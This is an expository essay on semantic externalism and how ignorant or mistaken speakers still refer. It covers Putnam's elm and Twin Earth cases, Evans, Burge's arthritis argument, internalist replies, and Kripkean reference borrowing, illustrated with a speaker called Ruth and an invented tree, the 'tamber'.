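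| "Water" on Twin Earth | mass noun, concrete | natural kind, liquid | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | XYZ |
| "Elm" | count noun, concrete | natural kind, tree | common, deciduous | elms |
| "Beech" | count noun, concrete | natural kind, tree | common, deciduous | beeches |

The markers and the stereotype describe what an individual speaker knows, but the extension does not. Listing "H2O" as the extension of "water" therefore does not imply that Oscar, or anyone else in 1750, knew water's chemical composition.

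Because the extension is part of the meaning, "elm" and "beech" differ in meaning even for someone who associates the same information with both. Putnam thus keeps the assumption that meaning determines extension and gives up the assumption that a speaker's psychological state determines what the speaker means. He reports that David Lewis instead left the extension out of the meaning, which gives the two words one meaning with two extensions. Putnam admits that, oddly, his own choice allows a bilingual speaker to understand two exact synonyms without knowing that they are synonyms. The German word *Buche* means beech, so it has the same description as "beech" in all four parts. But someone who understands both words might believe that a tree labelled "beech" is a beech and have no idea whether it is a *Buche*.

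### The least a speaker has to know

Putnam holds that speakers cannot rely on others for everything. He imagines someone who knows only that "tiger" applies to physical objects of some sort. This person could say that tigers take up space, and Putnam thinks his word would still be true of tigers. But if he pointed to a snowball and asked whether it was a tiger, there would be little point in discussing tigers with him, and other people would say that he does not know what the word means.

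Putnam therefore says that a speaker has acquired the word "tiger" only if two conditions hold. The speaker's use of the word must be acceptable to other people, and the speaker's situation in the world and in the community must be such that the word's extension is the set of tigers. The man with the snowball fails the first condition, but his word still has the same extension. Someone can thus refer to a kind by its name without being competent with the name.

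Putnam adds that a speaker can use a word so oddly that people no longer assign it its standard extension, but he does not say how odd the use must be. The man who stirs soup with his "elms" probably uses the word oddly enough, because his consistent use gives hearers another meaning to attribute to him, whereas a single question about a snowball does not.

A linguistic community decides how much a speaker must know to count as having acquired a word, and the requirement varies from word to word. To acquire "tiger", English speakers must know that tigers are striped and be able to tell them from leopards, but they can acquire "elm" without knowing the shape of an elm's leaves or being able to tell an elm from a beech. Putnam imagines a tribe in which anyone who could not recognise an elm would not count as knowing the tribe's word for it. Ruth's inability to recognise elms would count against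 her mastery of that word, but it does not count against her mastery of the English one.

Ruth's belief that elms are evergreen is a different matter, because Putnam includes "deciduous" in the stereotype. The standard requires speakers to know the conventional idea of an elm, even if that idea is false. A botanist who announced that elms were evergreen could still know that people think of them as trees that shed their leaves, but Ruth does not know this. If knowing this feature is compulsory, she has acquired only part of the word, like a person who knows that tigers are large cats but not that they are striped.

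Whether speakers have to know a given feature is an empirical question. In Putnam's idealised test, an adult with otherwise excellent English pretends never to have learned a word and asks people what it means. If they typically mention a feature, that is evidence that speakers have to know it. People would mention stripes if asked about tigers. If asked about elms, many would probably say only that they are a kind of tree, in which case Ruth passes. Putnam hedges his account of the elm stereotype, saying that he might be a very atypical speaker. Whatever its result, the test would show only how well Ruth has mastered the word. Her remark that elms keep their leaves all winter would still be a false claim about elms.

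Platts objects to counting the stereotype as part of the meaning. Putnam counts it because he thinks nobody can convey the use of "tiger" without conveying a few core facts. Platts answers that this is a good reason only if a description of a word's meaning must be usable for teaching the word, and Putnam never defends that requirement. Putnam also accepts that people can teach the word by pointing at a tiger, without stating the stereotype. Platts suspects that the stereotype is left over from the old idea that speakers know definitions of the words they use.

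An austere description of meaning would omit the stereotype and state only that "elm" is true of something if and only if it is an elm. Putnam rejects descriptions of this form in his criticism of the philosopher Donald Davidson, because we learn nothing from them about what the word means. If Putnam is right and "deciduous" is compulsory, Ruth has an incomplete grasp of the word, whereas she is simply wrong about elms if the stereotype is no part of the meaning.

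### Acquaintance, and knowing which thing one means

Other philosophers have demanded more than Putnam does. According to the review *The Reference Book. By John Hawthorne and David Manley* (2013), Russell found it "scarcely conceivable" that someone could make a judgement without knowing what it was about. He concluded that a person must be acquainted with a thing, meaning directly aware of it, to refer to it.

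This requirement is severe. Sainsbury (2025) explains in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that Russell came to think people are acquainted only with sense data, such as the colours and shapes that appear to them, and not with material objects. On this view, a person who says that Bismarck was an astute diplomat wants to say something about Bismarck himself, but can think of him only by description, perhaps as the first chancellor of the German Empire. If the same rule applied to trees, a forester who had spent thirty years among elms would be acquainted only with how they looked, so Ruth and everyone she might ask would fail the test. Sainsbury remarks that nobody now accepts the assumptions that lead to this result.

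In *The Varieties of Reference*, Evans (1982) kept a weaker requirement, which he called Russell's Principle. To think about an object, a person must know which object the thought is about. Evans takes this to mean being able to distinguish the object from all other things, and he mentions three ways of doing so: perceiving the object, being able to recognise it, or knowing a fact that is true of it alone.

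Evans develops the principle through what he calls adequate Ideas. He uses "Idea" to mean the concept of an individual thing, as Putnam explained in a review for the London Review of Books. The most basic Ideas identify a thing by what makes it different from everything else. The number three is identified as the third in the series of numbers, and a statue as the statue in a certain place at a certain time. Other Ideas are adequate if the thinker knows what it would be for the thing to be identical with something identified in the basic way. For example, someone looking at a statue can think "this statue" by knowing what it would be for it to be the statue at a particular place and time.

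Evans applies his principle only to thinking, not to referring, so he does not deny that Kripke's speaker, who knows only that Feynman was a physicist, refers to Feynman. On his view, the speaker can use the name to say something about Feynman, but cannot have the thought that the speaker's sentence normally expresses.

Evans also divides the users of a name into producers and consumers. Producers have dealings with the person, using the name, so they can bring in new information. Consumers cannot add to what the producers find out and must rely on it. Feynman's colleagues were producers, and Kripke's speaker is a consumer. Evans agrees that consumers refer, and that people can pick up a name just by hearing others use it. But he thinks consumers may not properly understand what is said with the name, including what they say themselves.

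Evans's published account concerns names, though his editor, John McDowell, reports that Evans had intended to write a partly parallel chapter on natural kind terms. The distinction between producers and consumers also fits "elm" well, with foresters as the producers and Ruth as a consumer. If Evans's view is extended to kinds, Ruth's word refers to elms, although she may be unable to think about them.

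### Reference without recognition

Devitt's arguments from ignorance and error count against any theory on which speakers must be able to identify what they refer to, whether by description or by recognition, because most competent users of "elm" cannot identify elms in either way. The child who tells his parents that their guest Tom is a nice man may fail to satisfy Russell's Principle in any of the three ways, but he still refers to Tom.

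Error is as much a problem for the view that recognition fixes reference as it is for the view that descriptions do. Suppose a man is sure he can recognise elms but always picks out beeches. If his ability to recognise a kind fixed what his word referred to, he would mean beech by "elm" and would never be wrong. A forester who told him that he had mixed up the two trees would then be mistaken about what the man had been saying.

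Devitt also gives an account of what it is to have an object in mind. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025), he argues that a speaker who uses a description such as "the man in the corner" to talk about a particular person has that person in mind because of a causal link, which he calls a grounding. The link forms when the person is the focus of the speaker's perception. Like Russell's account, Devitt's begins with contact between a speaker and a thing, but it does not require the speaker to know which thing it was.

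The two approaches give different results in one of Evans's own examples. Someone sees two steel balls that look exactly alike and later remembers only one of them, but cannot say anything that distinguishes it from the other. On Russell's Principle, this person does not know which ball is in question and so cannot think about it. On a causal account like Devitt's, the thought is about the ball the memory comes from, much as a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. Sainsbury thinks common sense supports the causal account here.

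These arguments show that a speaker can refer to a thing without being able to identify it, but Evans had not denied this. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates the claim that names refer to things because speakers think of those things from the claim that a speaker needs some means of identifying a thing to think of it. A philosopher who explains thinking of a thing by causal contact with it could accept the first claim and reject the second. Evans accepts the second, so he has to allow that consumers can refer to things they are not thinking of.

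Sainsbury rejects that result. He imagines a lecturer who tells novices that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher. The attentive students can then use Hume's name to refer to him. On Evans's view, some of them may be unable to think about Hume, although they can write essays about him. Sainsbury doubts that anyone could sort the essays that express thoughts about Hume from those that merely refer to him. He argues that a student who uses the name intends to refer to Hume, and that intending something about a person is already a way of thinking about that person. Evans had replied in advance that we should use theory, not ordinary ways of talking, to decide whether someone can say something without being able to think it. But the theory he has in mind includes Russell's Principle, which the example calls into question.

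Sainsbury adds that the principle may be easier to satisfy than Evans supposed. Kripke's speaker can say that he would ask to attend some lectures if the person in front of him were Feynman. He therefore seems to know what it would be for Feynman to be a person at a certain place and time, which is what an adequate Idea requires. Ruth could likewise say that she would have the tree outside her window pruned if it were an elm. If such remarks are enough, the principle excludes neither speaker, and Sainsbury cannot find a plausible argument for a stricter standard. A defender of Evans could reply that Ruth only repeats the word in a new sentence, without knowing what would make that sentence true. But it is hard to make this reply without assuming that knowing what an elm is means being able to identify one.

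Evans is right, however, that a person can say something without understanding it. Someone may learn from a bilingual friend when to utter a foreign sentence without knowing what it means. That person arguably says what the sentence means, but need not have the thought it expresses. Sainsbury accepts such cases but denies that people who learn a name in the usual way are in this position. Ruth is not in this position either, since she knows that "elm" is a word for a kind of tree, uses it in sentences of her own, and draws conclusions from what people tell her about elms. Sainsbury also points out that, for Burge, deferring to other speakers gives people access to thoughts as well as words, so Evans would have to explain why it does not do so for names.

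Knowing which kind a word stands for is more plausibly a condition for understanding the word fully. Suppose Ruth orders an elm from a nursery, and the nursery delivers a beech. She has grounds for complaint because she asked for an elm, but she will not complain because she cannot tell that anything is wrong. A forester who placed the same order would send the tree back. Although both ordered the same kind of tree, the forester understands "elm" better than Ruth does and can use that understanding to check whether the nursery has kept its promise.

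## Does a speaker who misunderstands a word still share other people's thoughts?

Evans allowed that someone like Ruth can refer to elms, but doubted that she could think about them. Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that such speakers can have the same thoughts as other people even if they are mistaken about what the word means, and that which thoughts they have depends partly on how other people use the word.

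### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Burge's argument is a thought experiment in three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, as any dictionary could have told him. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
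2. Now imagine that the man had lived in a different community, where doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh. Up to the moment he speaks to his doctor, everything else about him is the same. He has the same diseases and pains, and he hears and says the same words. In both communities he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody ever encouraged or discouraged him from applying it to his thigh.
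3. In the second community, the man does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He probably has no beliefs about arthritis as such, because "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, he has no other word for it, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion.

| | The man in his actual community | The man in the imagined community |
|---|---|---|
| His body, his pains and the words he hears | the same | the same |
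| What "arthritis" applies to | inflammation of the joints | that and other rheumatoid ailments |
| His belief about his thigh | that he has arthritis there | that he has one of this wider group of ailments there |
| Whether the belief is true | no | yes |

Burge concludes that what a person believes depends partly on the community, because nothing else differs between the two cases. The doctor's answer does not create the difference, since, as Burge notes, the man could have died as soon as he had voiced his fear.

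The argument relies on reports of belief. The words after "believes that" usually tell us how someone thinks of a thing, as well as which thing it is. Gorse and furze are the same plant, but a gardener who doesn't know this can believe that gorse is prickly without believing that furze is. The two patients' words differ more than "gorse" and "furze" do, because they are not true of the same ailments.

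MIT OpenCourseWare's *Burge, ‘Individualism and the mental’* asks students to explain Burge's further remark that the thought experiment works in reverse. Suppose the man correctly believes that arthritis occurs only in joints. In the imagined community, a man with the same body and history would misunderstand the word. So what people think depends on their community even when they make no mistake.

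### What Burge adds to Putnam

In 1975, Putnam thought that Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have exactly the same thoughts, although their word "water" referred to different liquids. Burge disagreed. Briscoe (2006) explains in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* that if "water" means different things on the two planets, it also contributes differently to reports of what the two men believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists this extension from words to mental states as one of the ways Burge went beyond Putnam.

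A thought can be in the head even though the outside world helps determine which thought it is. In the same way, a banknote can be in a wallet even though where it was printed is what makes it a banknote rather than a perfect forgery. *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes a similar point against Putnam's slogan that meanings are not in the head. On Burge's view, meanings are in the head, but the outside world helps make them the meanings they are.

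The patient's mistake also differs from those in Putnam's examples. Oscar was ignorant of chemistry and Putnam could not recognise elms, but the patient is wrong about which ailments the definition of "arthritis" covers. Burge's two communities can also have the same ailments and differ only in how they group them, so he does not need a planet with a different liquid or different trees.

Burge's argument applies to Ruth even if "deciduous" is part of the definition of "elm". A woman with Ruth's body and history could live in a community where "elm" is the usual word for holm oaks. If she said that elms keep their leaves all winter, she would be expressing a true belief about holm oaks, whereas Ruth has a false belief about elms.

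Some critics find the idea of incomplete understanding unclear. Abath's *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is* proposes to explain having a concept as knowing what something is, which a person can know in part. The patient knows that arthritis is a painful disease that stiffens the joints, but not that it is confined to them. Ruth knows even less about what an elm is, but she knows that it is a tree.

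### Whether the mistake is only about a word

One objection is that the patient's false belief is about the word "arthritis" rather than the disease. He thinks the word applies to the ailment in his thigh, a mistake that checking a dictionary would have corrected.

The patient does have a false belief about the word, but that doesn't rule out a false belief about his thigh. Someone who misreads a railway timetable is wrong about what it says and, as a result, about when the train leaves. The patient went to the doctor because he was worried about his leg.

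The objection also deals with only one of the patient's beliefs. He also believes that he has had arthritis for years and that his father had it, and the man in the imagined community has neither belief. One such difference is enough for Burge's argument. To rule out every such difference, an objector would have to say that all the beliefs the patient expresses with "arthritis" are about the word, including those he shares with his doctor.

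Burge rejects such reinterpretations because they do not fit the way people attribute beliefs to each other. National Tsing Hua University's *Discussion Questions for the Book Symposium on Tyler Burge's Works* asks why a claim about the nature of the mind should depend on linguistic practice. Burge later wrote that if he rewrote his paper, he would mainly change some of its emphasis on the philosophy of language. Belief reports are still evidence about what people believe, but a critic can reply that they are too loose to show how minds work.

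Seymour (1992), in *Les experiences de Burge et les contenus de pensee*, takes up a reply of this sort from Brian Loar. He argues that the arthritis case affects only how we attribute attitudes, not the contents of thought as cognitive psychology distinguishes them. This has some appeal. Both patients worry about their thighs and go to the doctor, and a psychologist may want to explain their behaviour in the same way. Burge can agree that they have much in common. But if they share a content, that content alone cannot determine whether their beliefs are true, since one of them is right and the other wrong. To ask whether Ruth is wrong about elms, we need a kind of content that can be true or false of elms.

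### Whether charity requires another interpretation

According to the principle of charity, we should interpret people as having mostly true and reasonable beliefs. Sometimes this means not giving their words the standard meanings. Davidson's *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* opens with the radio writer Goodman Ace, whose style Mark Singer imitated with phrases such as "take for granite". We interpret this as "take for granted". Davidson also held that we must presume that speakers usually know what they mean. A critic of Burge could therefore say that the patient has his own, wider concept, which covers ailments of the joints and the thigh, and that what he told his doctor was true.

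When corrected, a man who says "granite" for "granted" will change the word and stand by his claim, whereas the patient withdraws his. If the patient had meant the wider group of ailments, the doctor would have misunderstood him and he would have had no reason to give up his belief, so the charitable interpretation removes one mistake only by attributing another to him. The critic could answer that the patient drops the sentence because he adopts the doctor's meaning when corrected. That would explain why he stops saying it, but not why he thinks he was wrong.

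Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, accepts that Burge's thought experiments are not deductive proofs and that other interpretations are possible. She objects that these interpretations require us to reinterpret much of what people say. Speakers differ slightly in how they would apply almost any word to unusual cases. If each difference gave them different concepts, few people would share beliefs about arthritis, and it would be hard to generalise about what people with such beliefs do.

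The principle of charity need not count against externalism. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends a version that he considers compatible with it. Burge can also reinterpret the man who stirs his soup with "elms" and still take the patient's words literally, because the patient makes one mistake about a disease he otherwise understands fairly well, and accepts the doctor's correction.

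### Whether speakers' own explanations fix what they mean

Another objection is that a speaker's word means whatever the speaker would say it means if asked to explain it carefully. The patient would not limit arthritis to the joints, so his word would also cover the ailment in his thigh.

In a later reply that Briscoe describes, Burge distinguishes two notions of meaning. A word's explicational meaning is how the speaker would explain their understanding of it after some reflection. Its translational meaning is its exact translation in the speaker's idiolect, or personal language. Burge holds that these can differ. The patient's explanation allows for arthritis in the thigh, but the right translation of his word is still "arthritis".

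An example from Burge's *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986), which Sawyer discusses, supports this distinction. A man can recognise sofas and knows what everyone says about them, but begins to suspect that they are works of art or religious objects rather than furniture for sitting on. He proposes sensible ways to test his theory. If his theory fixed what "sofa" meant for him, the word would apply only to works of art or religious objects, and no test could show that sofas were something else, so he is better described as having a false theory about sofas.

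In Burge's second version of the story, the objects that look like sofas are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. A man with the same body and history as the first would be right to doubt that they were furniture. The two men have different thoughts, although neither misunderstands the word. Sawyer contrasts them with someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" and so has only a partial grasp of the concept. Ruth is more like this speaker, because she cannot reliably tell which trees are elms.

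The philosopher Åsa Maria Wikforss uses the idea that accepted definitions can be wrong to challenge the arthritis argument. According to Sawyer, Wikforss suggests that the patient may not have made a conceptual mistake. The two communities might have different theories about the same disease, and the imagined one could even be our own community after further medical discoveries. If so, "arthritis" would not have to express different concepts in the two communities.

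Sawyer answers that Burge is entitled to stipulate that, in the actual community, "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. The patient's neighbours may be unable to rule out that their definition is wrong, but that does not make it wrong in the story. This reply seems right, although it leaves open how often a real dispute is about a definition rather than a theory. Wikforss allows that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis, so she and Burge agree that his mistake does not prevent him from thinking about arthritis. They disagree about whether his thoughts depend on his community.

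The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few philosophers now deny Burge's general view that the nature of most thoughts depends on things outside the thinker. But it lists five separate arguments for that view, including arguments about perception, so someone can accept the view without being convinced by the arthritis case.

### Externalism without the community

Briscoe agrees with Putnam that what people mean can depend on their surroundings. But he denies that it can go beyond their own understanding, so he rejects Putnam's claim that ordinary speakers rely on experts to fix the extension of words such as "gold".

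Briscoe thinks Putnam confuses two meanings of "fixing the extension". One is being able to tell which things are gold, and most people do need experts for this. The other is making "gold" true of some things and not others. A speaker can do this by intending the word to apply to whatever has the same underlying structure as standard samples, as long as the samples share one, even if she doesn't know what it is. Experts can then tell her whether a ring is gold, but they do not determine what she means by "gold". Briscoe notes that Putnam later denied that expert knowledge explains why "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

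This is still a form of externalism, because the speaker explains her word by pointing to samples. The same gesture on another planet could pick out a different metal. Her understanding of the word would then differ too, so the word would still not mean anything beyond what she understands by it.

Briscoe treats "elm" differently from "gold", following the philosopher Michael Dummett. Testing gold takes an expert, but elms and beeches differ visibly in their leaves, bark and wood. Briscoe thinks a speaker who cannot tell them apart and has no special knowledge of elms does not fully know what "elm" means in English. Such a speaker can still pass on information about elms or ask whether a tree is an elm, much as a driver can report that the mechanic wants to replace a gasket without knowing what a gasket is.

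In a speaker's own idiolect, "elm" may mean something like "tree of the species that the experts I rely on call 'elm'", a suggestion Putnam attributes to Searle. Putnam objected that this cannot be the meaning of the English word, because the German word *Ulme* would then not be synonymous with it. Briscoe replies that Searle was describing what one speaker means, not what the word means in English.

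On this view, Ruth's word is true of elms, because those are the trees experts call "elms", and her remark about their leaves is false. But her concept differs from the forester's, because he can think of elms as trees he recognises, while she thinks of them as the trees experts call "elms". They disagree about elms even though they don't fully share each other's thoughts.

Briscoe's argument works better against Putnam than against Burge. Briscoe could say that the patient gives "arthritis" a non-standard meaning, but then what the patient told his doctor was true, and it is puzzling that he took it back. Briscoe could instead say that the patient means "whatever doctors call 'arthritis'". This explains the retraction, but it makes what the patient is talking about depend on how doctors use the word, much as Burge claimed. Briscoe and Burge would then disagree only about whether the patient's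 own understanding includes that dependence.

Gemstone names raise a similar difficulty. Briscoe reports the philosopher Joe LaPorte's observation that "topaz" once referred only to a yellow mineral, but experts now also use it for blue, brown and pink varieties. They still distinguish rubies from sapphires, though these are the same chemical compound in different colours. Someone who intends "ruby" to apply to whatever has the same structure as red samples would have to count sapphires as rubies. Most people would presumably follow the experts in both cases, so an intention about structure does not explain what they mean. However, Briscoe claims only that his position is possible, not that speakers actually have such intentions.

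### Meaning without reference

Burge, Putnam and Briscoe all assume that words such as "water" have extensions, but the linguist Noam Chomsky doubts it. Pietroski's *Semantic Internalism* defends Chomsky's view that human minds generate meanings, which are internal to those minds. A theory of meaning should explain why "Darcy is eager to please" is about Darcy pleasing other people, while "Darcy is easy to please" is about other people pleasing Darcy. English speakers know this without knowing who Darcy is. They also know that "The duck is ready to eat" can be about a hungry duck or a cooked one. Knowing what "duck" refers to does not explain why the sentence has exactly those two readings.

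Pietroski also argues that people use words too flexibly for each to have a single extension. Someone can call one book too heavy to carry and say another got a good review, although a review is usually about the text rather than the paper. A house can be green when only its outside is green, but green paint is green all the way through.

"Water" is also flexible in this way. Segal describes Chomsky's example of someone putting tea leaves into a reservoir to purify the water. The liquid from the tap may be chemically the same as a cup of tea in a restaurant, but people call only the tap liquid "water". Pietroski infers that speakers can use "water" to express several related concepts. One of these may apply only to H2O, and Putnam's story encourages readers to use that concept, but this does not show that the word always applies only to H2O.

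These examples are good evidence against the view that a word has the same extension on every occasion, but weaker evidence against the view that a word, as someone uses it on a particular occasion, is true of certain things and not others. Putnam had already allowed that what counts as water varies with people's interests. The facts about "eager" and "easy" also don't show that reference is no part of meaning, since a theory could explain both those facts and reference.

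Pietroski accepts that people can be badly wrong about a thing and still talk about it. He agrees with Kripke that someone who has seen a few whales can make claims about them, even false ones, and pass the word on. But he thinks this may be a fact about concepts that people sometimes use nouns to express, rather than about the extensions of the nouns. Chomsky also leaves room for deference, suggesting in a passage Briscoe quotes that a person's mental entry for a word can indicate that other people will fill in the details.

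On this view, the word "elm" has no extension, whether Ruth or the forester uses it, so her false belief cannot take one away. The word might express a way of thinking about living trees on one occasion and about timber on another, as in "The table is elm". But Ruth can still use it to talk about elms if the concept she expresses is suitably connected to them through other speakers. In that case, she and the forester are talking about the same trees, and she is wrong about their leaves.

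## How does a word's reference reach a speaker who knows little?

If Ruth's beliefs don't connect her word "elm" to elms, something else must. Kripke answers that some people deal with a thing and name it, and everyone else gets the name from them. He says of gold, "Others have discovered this kind of thing and we have heard of it." He offered this as a better picture than the description theory, not as a finished theory, and later philosophers have had to work out the details.

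In this picture, reference fixing is the event or practice by which a word first comes to stand for something. Reference borrowing is acquiring a word, along with its reference, from other speakers. Philosophers who accept the picture disagree about what a borrower must intend.

### How a word first gets its reference

Nobody knows who first called a tree an elm, so an invented word makes a simpler example. A botanist finds some unfamiliar trees, points at one and says, "I'll call this kind of tree a tamber." She fixes the word's reference by pointing, but the tree belongs to several kinds, so something must settle which one she named. On Devitt's account, the word gets its reference mainly through perception, because seeing the trees gives the botanist and anyone with her a grounding in the kind.

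She could also have named the kind without seeing it. Suppose she finds pollen in lake mud, knows of no tree that produces it, and calls whatever kind of tree shed it a "tamber". Leverrier may have named Neptune in a similar way.

A description that fixes a word's reference need not give its meaning. Kripke believed that the yard was originally the distance from King Henry I's nose to the fingertip of his outstretched arm. If an accident had shortened the king's arm, that distance would have been less than a yard. Similarly, the trees in the valley would still have been tambers if their pollen had never reached the lake.

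The description may even be false. People picked out Phosphorus as the morning star, but it is a planet. Kripke thinks that in such cases a more cautious description really fixes the reference. So if the tambers in the valley turned out to be giant grasses, like bamboos, and not trees, the botanist would still have named them.

The descriptions that people use in naming differ from the ones description theorists usually have in mind. As Raatikainen points out, parents cannot pick out the baby they are naming by its famous deeds, because it has not done any yet. The botanist also cannot use "the kind that people call 'tamber'", because nobody calls anything that yet. Descriptions that mention the word might explain how later speakers refer, but not how the word first got its reference.

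Later contact with a kind can strengthen a word's connection to it. Devitt holds that people ground a word again when they apply it to something they are perceiving. Raatikainen adds that a name introduced by description can become grounded in perception this way. If the botanist started from pollen and a colleague later found the living trees, the word would no longer depend on the pollen alone.

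### From the botanist to a reader

The word can then travel a long way from the valley:

1. The botanist describes the trees in a letter to a colleague, who has never seen one but includes them in a handbook.
2. A journalist reads the handbook carelessly and reports that tambers have black leaves.
3. A novelist who has read the report makes a ghost appear beneath a tamber, without saying what a tamber is.
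4. Ruth reads the novel, guesses that a tamber is a tree and asks a friend whether any grow near her city.

On Kripke's picture, Ruth has asked about the kind that the botanist named, even though nobody gave her a description that fits only that kind and the journalist's description was false. Nor does she need to know how the botanist fixed the reference. The word's reference reached her because each person used the word for the same kind as the person before.

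A speaker can even borrow a word from someone who says nothing true with it. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch imagines that Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. Her questions are about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

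Philosophers often call this the causal theory of reference, but Raatikainen warns that the label is misleading. On this theory, a word's reference depends on the chain of communication that connects the speaker's use of the word with its first uses, not on whatever caused the speaker to say it. A novel caused Ruth to say "tamber", but she was not talking about the novel.

Borrowing a word's reference requires some understanding, but not much. According to Raatikainen, Devitt thinks a borrower must realise that a string of sounds is serving as a name, which a worm cannot do. Raatikainen imagines Jack, who speaks no French but thinks of each French name he hears or reads as standing for whatever it refers to. On one recent description theory, that is enough for Jack to refer with all of them. Raatikainen considers this result contrary to the spirit of the description theory, but he allows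 that supporters of borrowing might accept it.

### What a borrower has to intend

To borrow a word's reference, a speaker must do more than repeat the word. In a passage that Devitt quotes, Kripke requires anyone who picks up a name to intend, "when he learns it", to refer to whatever the person who passed it on was referring to. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition, because he is giving the name a new reference.

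This condition could bring the description theory back. Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, argue that it does, using two principles:

- If a speaker intends a word to refer to whatever has a certain property, it does, and it does so because of that intention.
- If a relation such as a chain of speakers explains what a word refers to, the speaker must intend the word to refer to whatever stands in that relation.

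Kripke accepts at least something like the first principle. He grants that people can decide to use "Gödel" to mean whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that if they stick to this decision, they will refer to Schmidt in his story. If we also accept the second principle, Ruth must intend "tamber" to refer to the kind at the start of the chain. The first principle implies that this intention explains what her word refers to. The result is a form of causal descriptivism.

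To avoid this conclusion, a defender of Kripke can reject the second principle. Koch's discussion separates two questions about it. One is whether a speaker needs a positive intention to follow other people's use, or only has to lack an intention to depart from it. The other is whether the requirement applies when the speaker learns the word or whenever the speaker uses it. The main positions are:

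| What the speaker needs | When learning the word | At every later use |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to use it as others do | Kripke, as Devitt reads him; Devitt; Koch, for human speakers | Searle's reading of Kripke; Kipper and Soysal |
| Only the absence of a contrary intention | Raatikainen, tentatively | Koch |

Searle quoted Kripke's condition in 1983 but took it to apply to every use of a name, and so inferred that each use comes with a description, roughly "the object referred to by the person from whom I got the name". Devitt replies that Searle overlooked the words "when he learns it". When borrowing a name, a speaker must intend to use it with the lender's reference, but need not have the lender in mind when using it later. Devitt adds that Kripke had criticised Strawson's account of borrowing because it required speakers to know about the people they had borrowed from.

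In a passage that Koch quotes, Kripke says that a speaker who has heard of Feynman may refer to him without remembering who first mentioned him. The speaker therefore cannot need an intention about a particular person they remember hearing the name from. Searle's description is compatible with this case, since someone can intend to follow "whoever I got the name from" without knowing who that was.

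The description fails in a more extreme case. Suppose Ruth forgets the novel entirely and comes to believe that she learned the word "tamber" from her aunt on a childhood walk, though her aunt never used it. If Ruth intends to follow her aunt, her intention leads to no kind of tree, but the real chain still leads to the botanist's. Devitt holds that a speaker need not even know that she has borrowed a word. For someone who has forgotten the source, the option that fits best is therefore that she needs no positive intention when she later uses the word, as long as she does not decide to use it differently.

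Koch gives a further reason to prefer this option, which is that people use most words automatically, without deciding each time to follow anyone. He still thinks human speakers need a positive intention when they learn a word, to connect their future use with other people's past use. They need only intend to use the word for whatever others use it for. If they had to intend to refer to a particular thing, they would apparently need to know which thing it was, and borrowing was supposed to make that unnecessary. Koch treats the intention as one way of making this connection, so he can ask whether a language model's training could make it instead.

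Raatikainen suspects that even the learner needs no positive intention. Perhaps it is enough to understand roughly how names work and not decide to use this one in a new way. His suggestion fits Ruth well, since she just read on and later repeated the word. But if "intending to use it as others do" means no more than picking up a word as part of a shared language, his view may differ little from Koch's.

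### Whether a speaker can change her mind

Kipper and Soysal object that Devitt's view gives speakers too little control over their words. They imagine that Burge's patient intends to follow the experts when he first hears "arthritis", but later decides to use it for a wider group of ailments that includes muscle inflammation. This seems possible, and his word would then have a new reference. But they argue that if only his intention when he learned the word mattered, he could never change what he meant by it.

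Koch answers that they have misunderstood Devitt's view. Devitt claims that a borrowed word can keep its reference without the speaker continuing to intend to follow others. He does not claim that it keeps its reference whatever the speaker later intends. Koch and Devitt can therefore agree that the patient's new decision changes what his word refers to.

Kipper and Soysal had considered a weaker principle of this kind and thought it might be a more charitable reading of Devitt. They reject it because they think speakers are never truly indifferent. On their account, intending a word to refer to the things with a certain property means being disposed to adjust the beliefs one expresses with the word in light of any information about those things. Speakers need not be aware of this disposition.

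Kipper and Soysal give the example of Fritz, who has named his aardvark "Napoleon" and one day learns that the aardvark he is walking is not the one he named. If he stops believing that he is walking Napoleon, this shows that he still intends to comply with the original naming. If he keeps the belief, he treats the original naming as irrelevant, and the name has plausibly changed its reference. They see no third possibility, so they conclude that Fritz has the intention to comply whenever the original naming still determines what he refers to.

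This is a better argument than the one about the patient, and Koch's answer does not deal with it. But it depends on counting a disposition to revise one's beliefs as an intention. Suppose someone tells Ruth that the trees at the start of the chain have red bark, and she concludes that tambers have red bark. Kripke would expect her to, because on his view those are the trees she has been talking about, and she knows roughly how people pass words on. Her reaction is evidence of what her word refers to, but it does not show that her disposition to react this way gave the word its reference.

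### Borrowing without deference

Deference is a speaker's readiness to let others, often experts, settle what a word applies to. Devitt complains that philosophers often confuse it with reference borrowing. He traces talk of deference to Evans's criticism of the causal theory, and thinks Putnam may have encouraged it by saying he gave up his right to be the authority on what his own words denote.

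A speaker can borrow a word without deferring to anyone. Suppose a carpenter learned "elm" from his father and is sure that the tree by his gate is an elm. A forester tells him it is a hornbeam, and he says the forester is wrong. He doesn't defer to the forester, but they still disagree about whether the tree is an elm. He would change the word's meaning only if he decided to call trees like this one "elms" regardless of what the foresters' word stood for.

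A speaker can also defer to someone else about what a word applies to without having borrowed the word. The botanist did not get "tamber" from anyone, but if she finds an odd sapling on the edge of the valley, she may let a geneticist decide whether it is a tamber.

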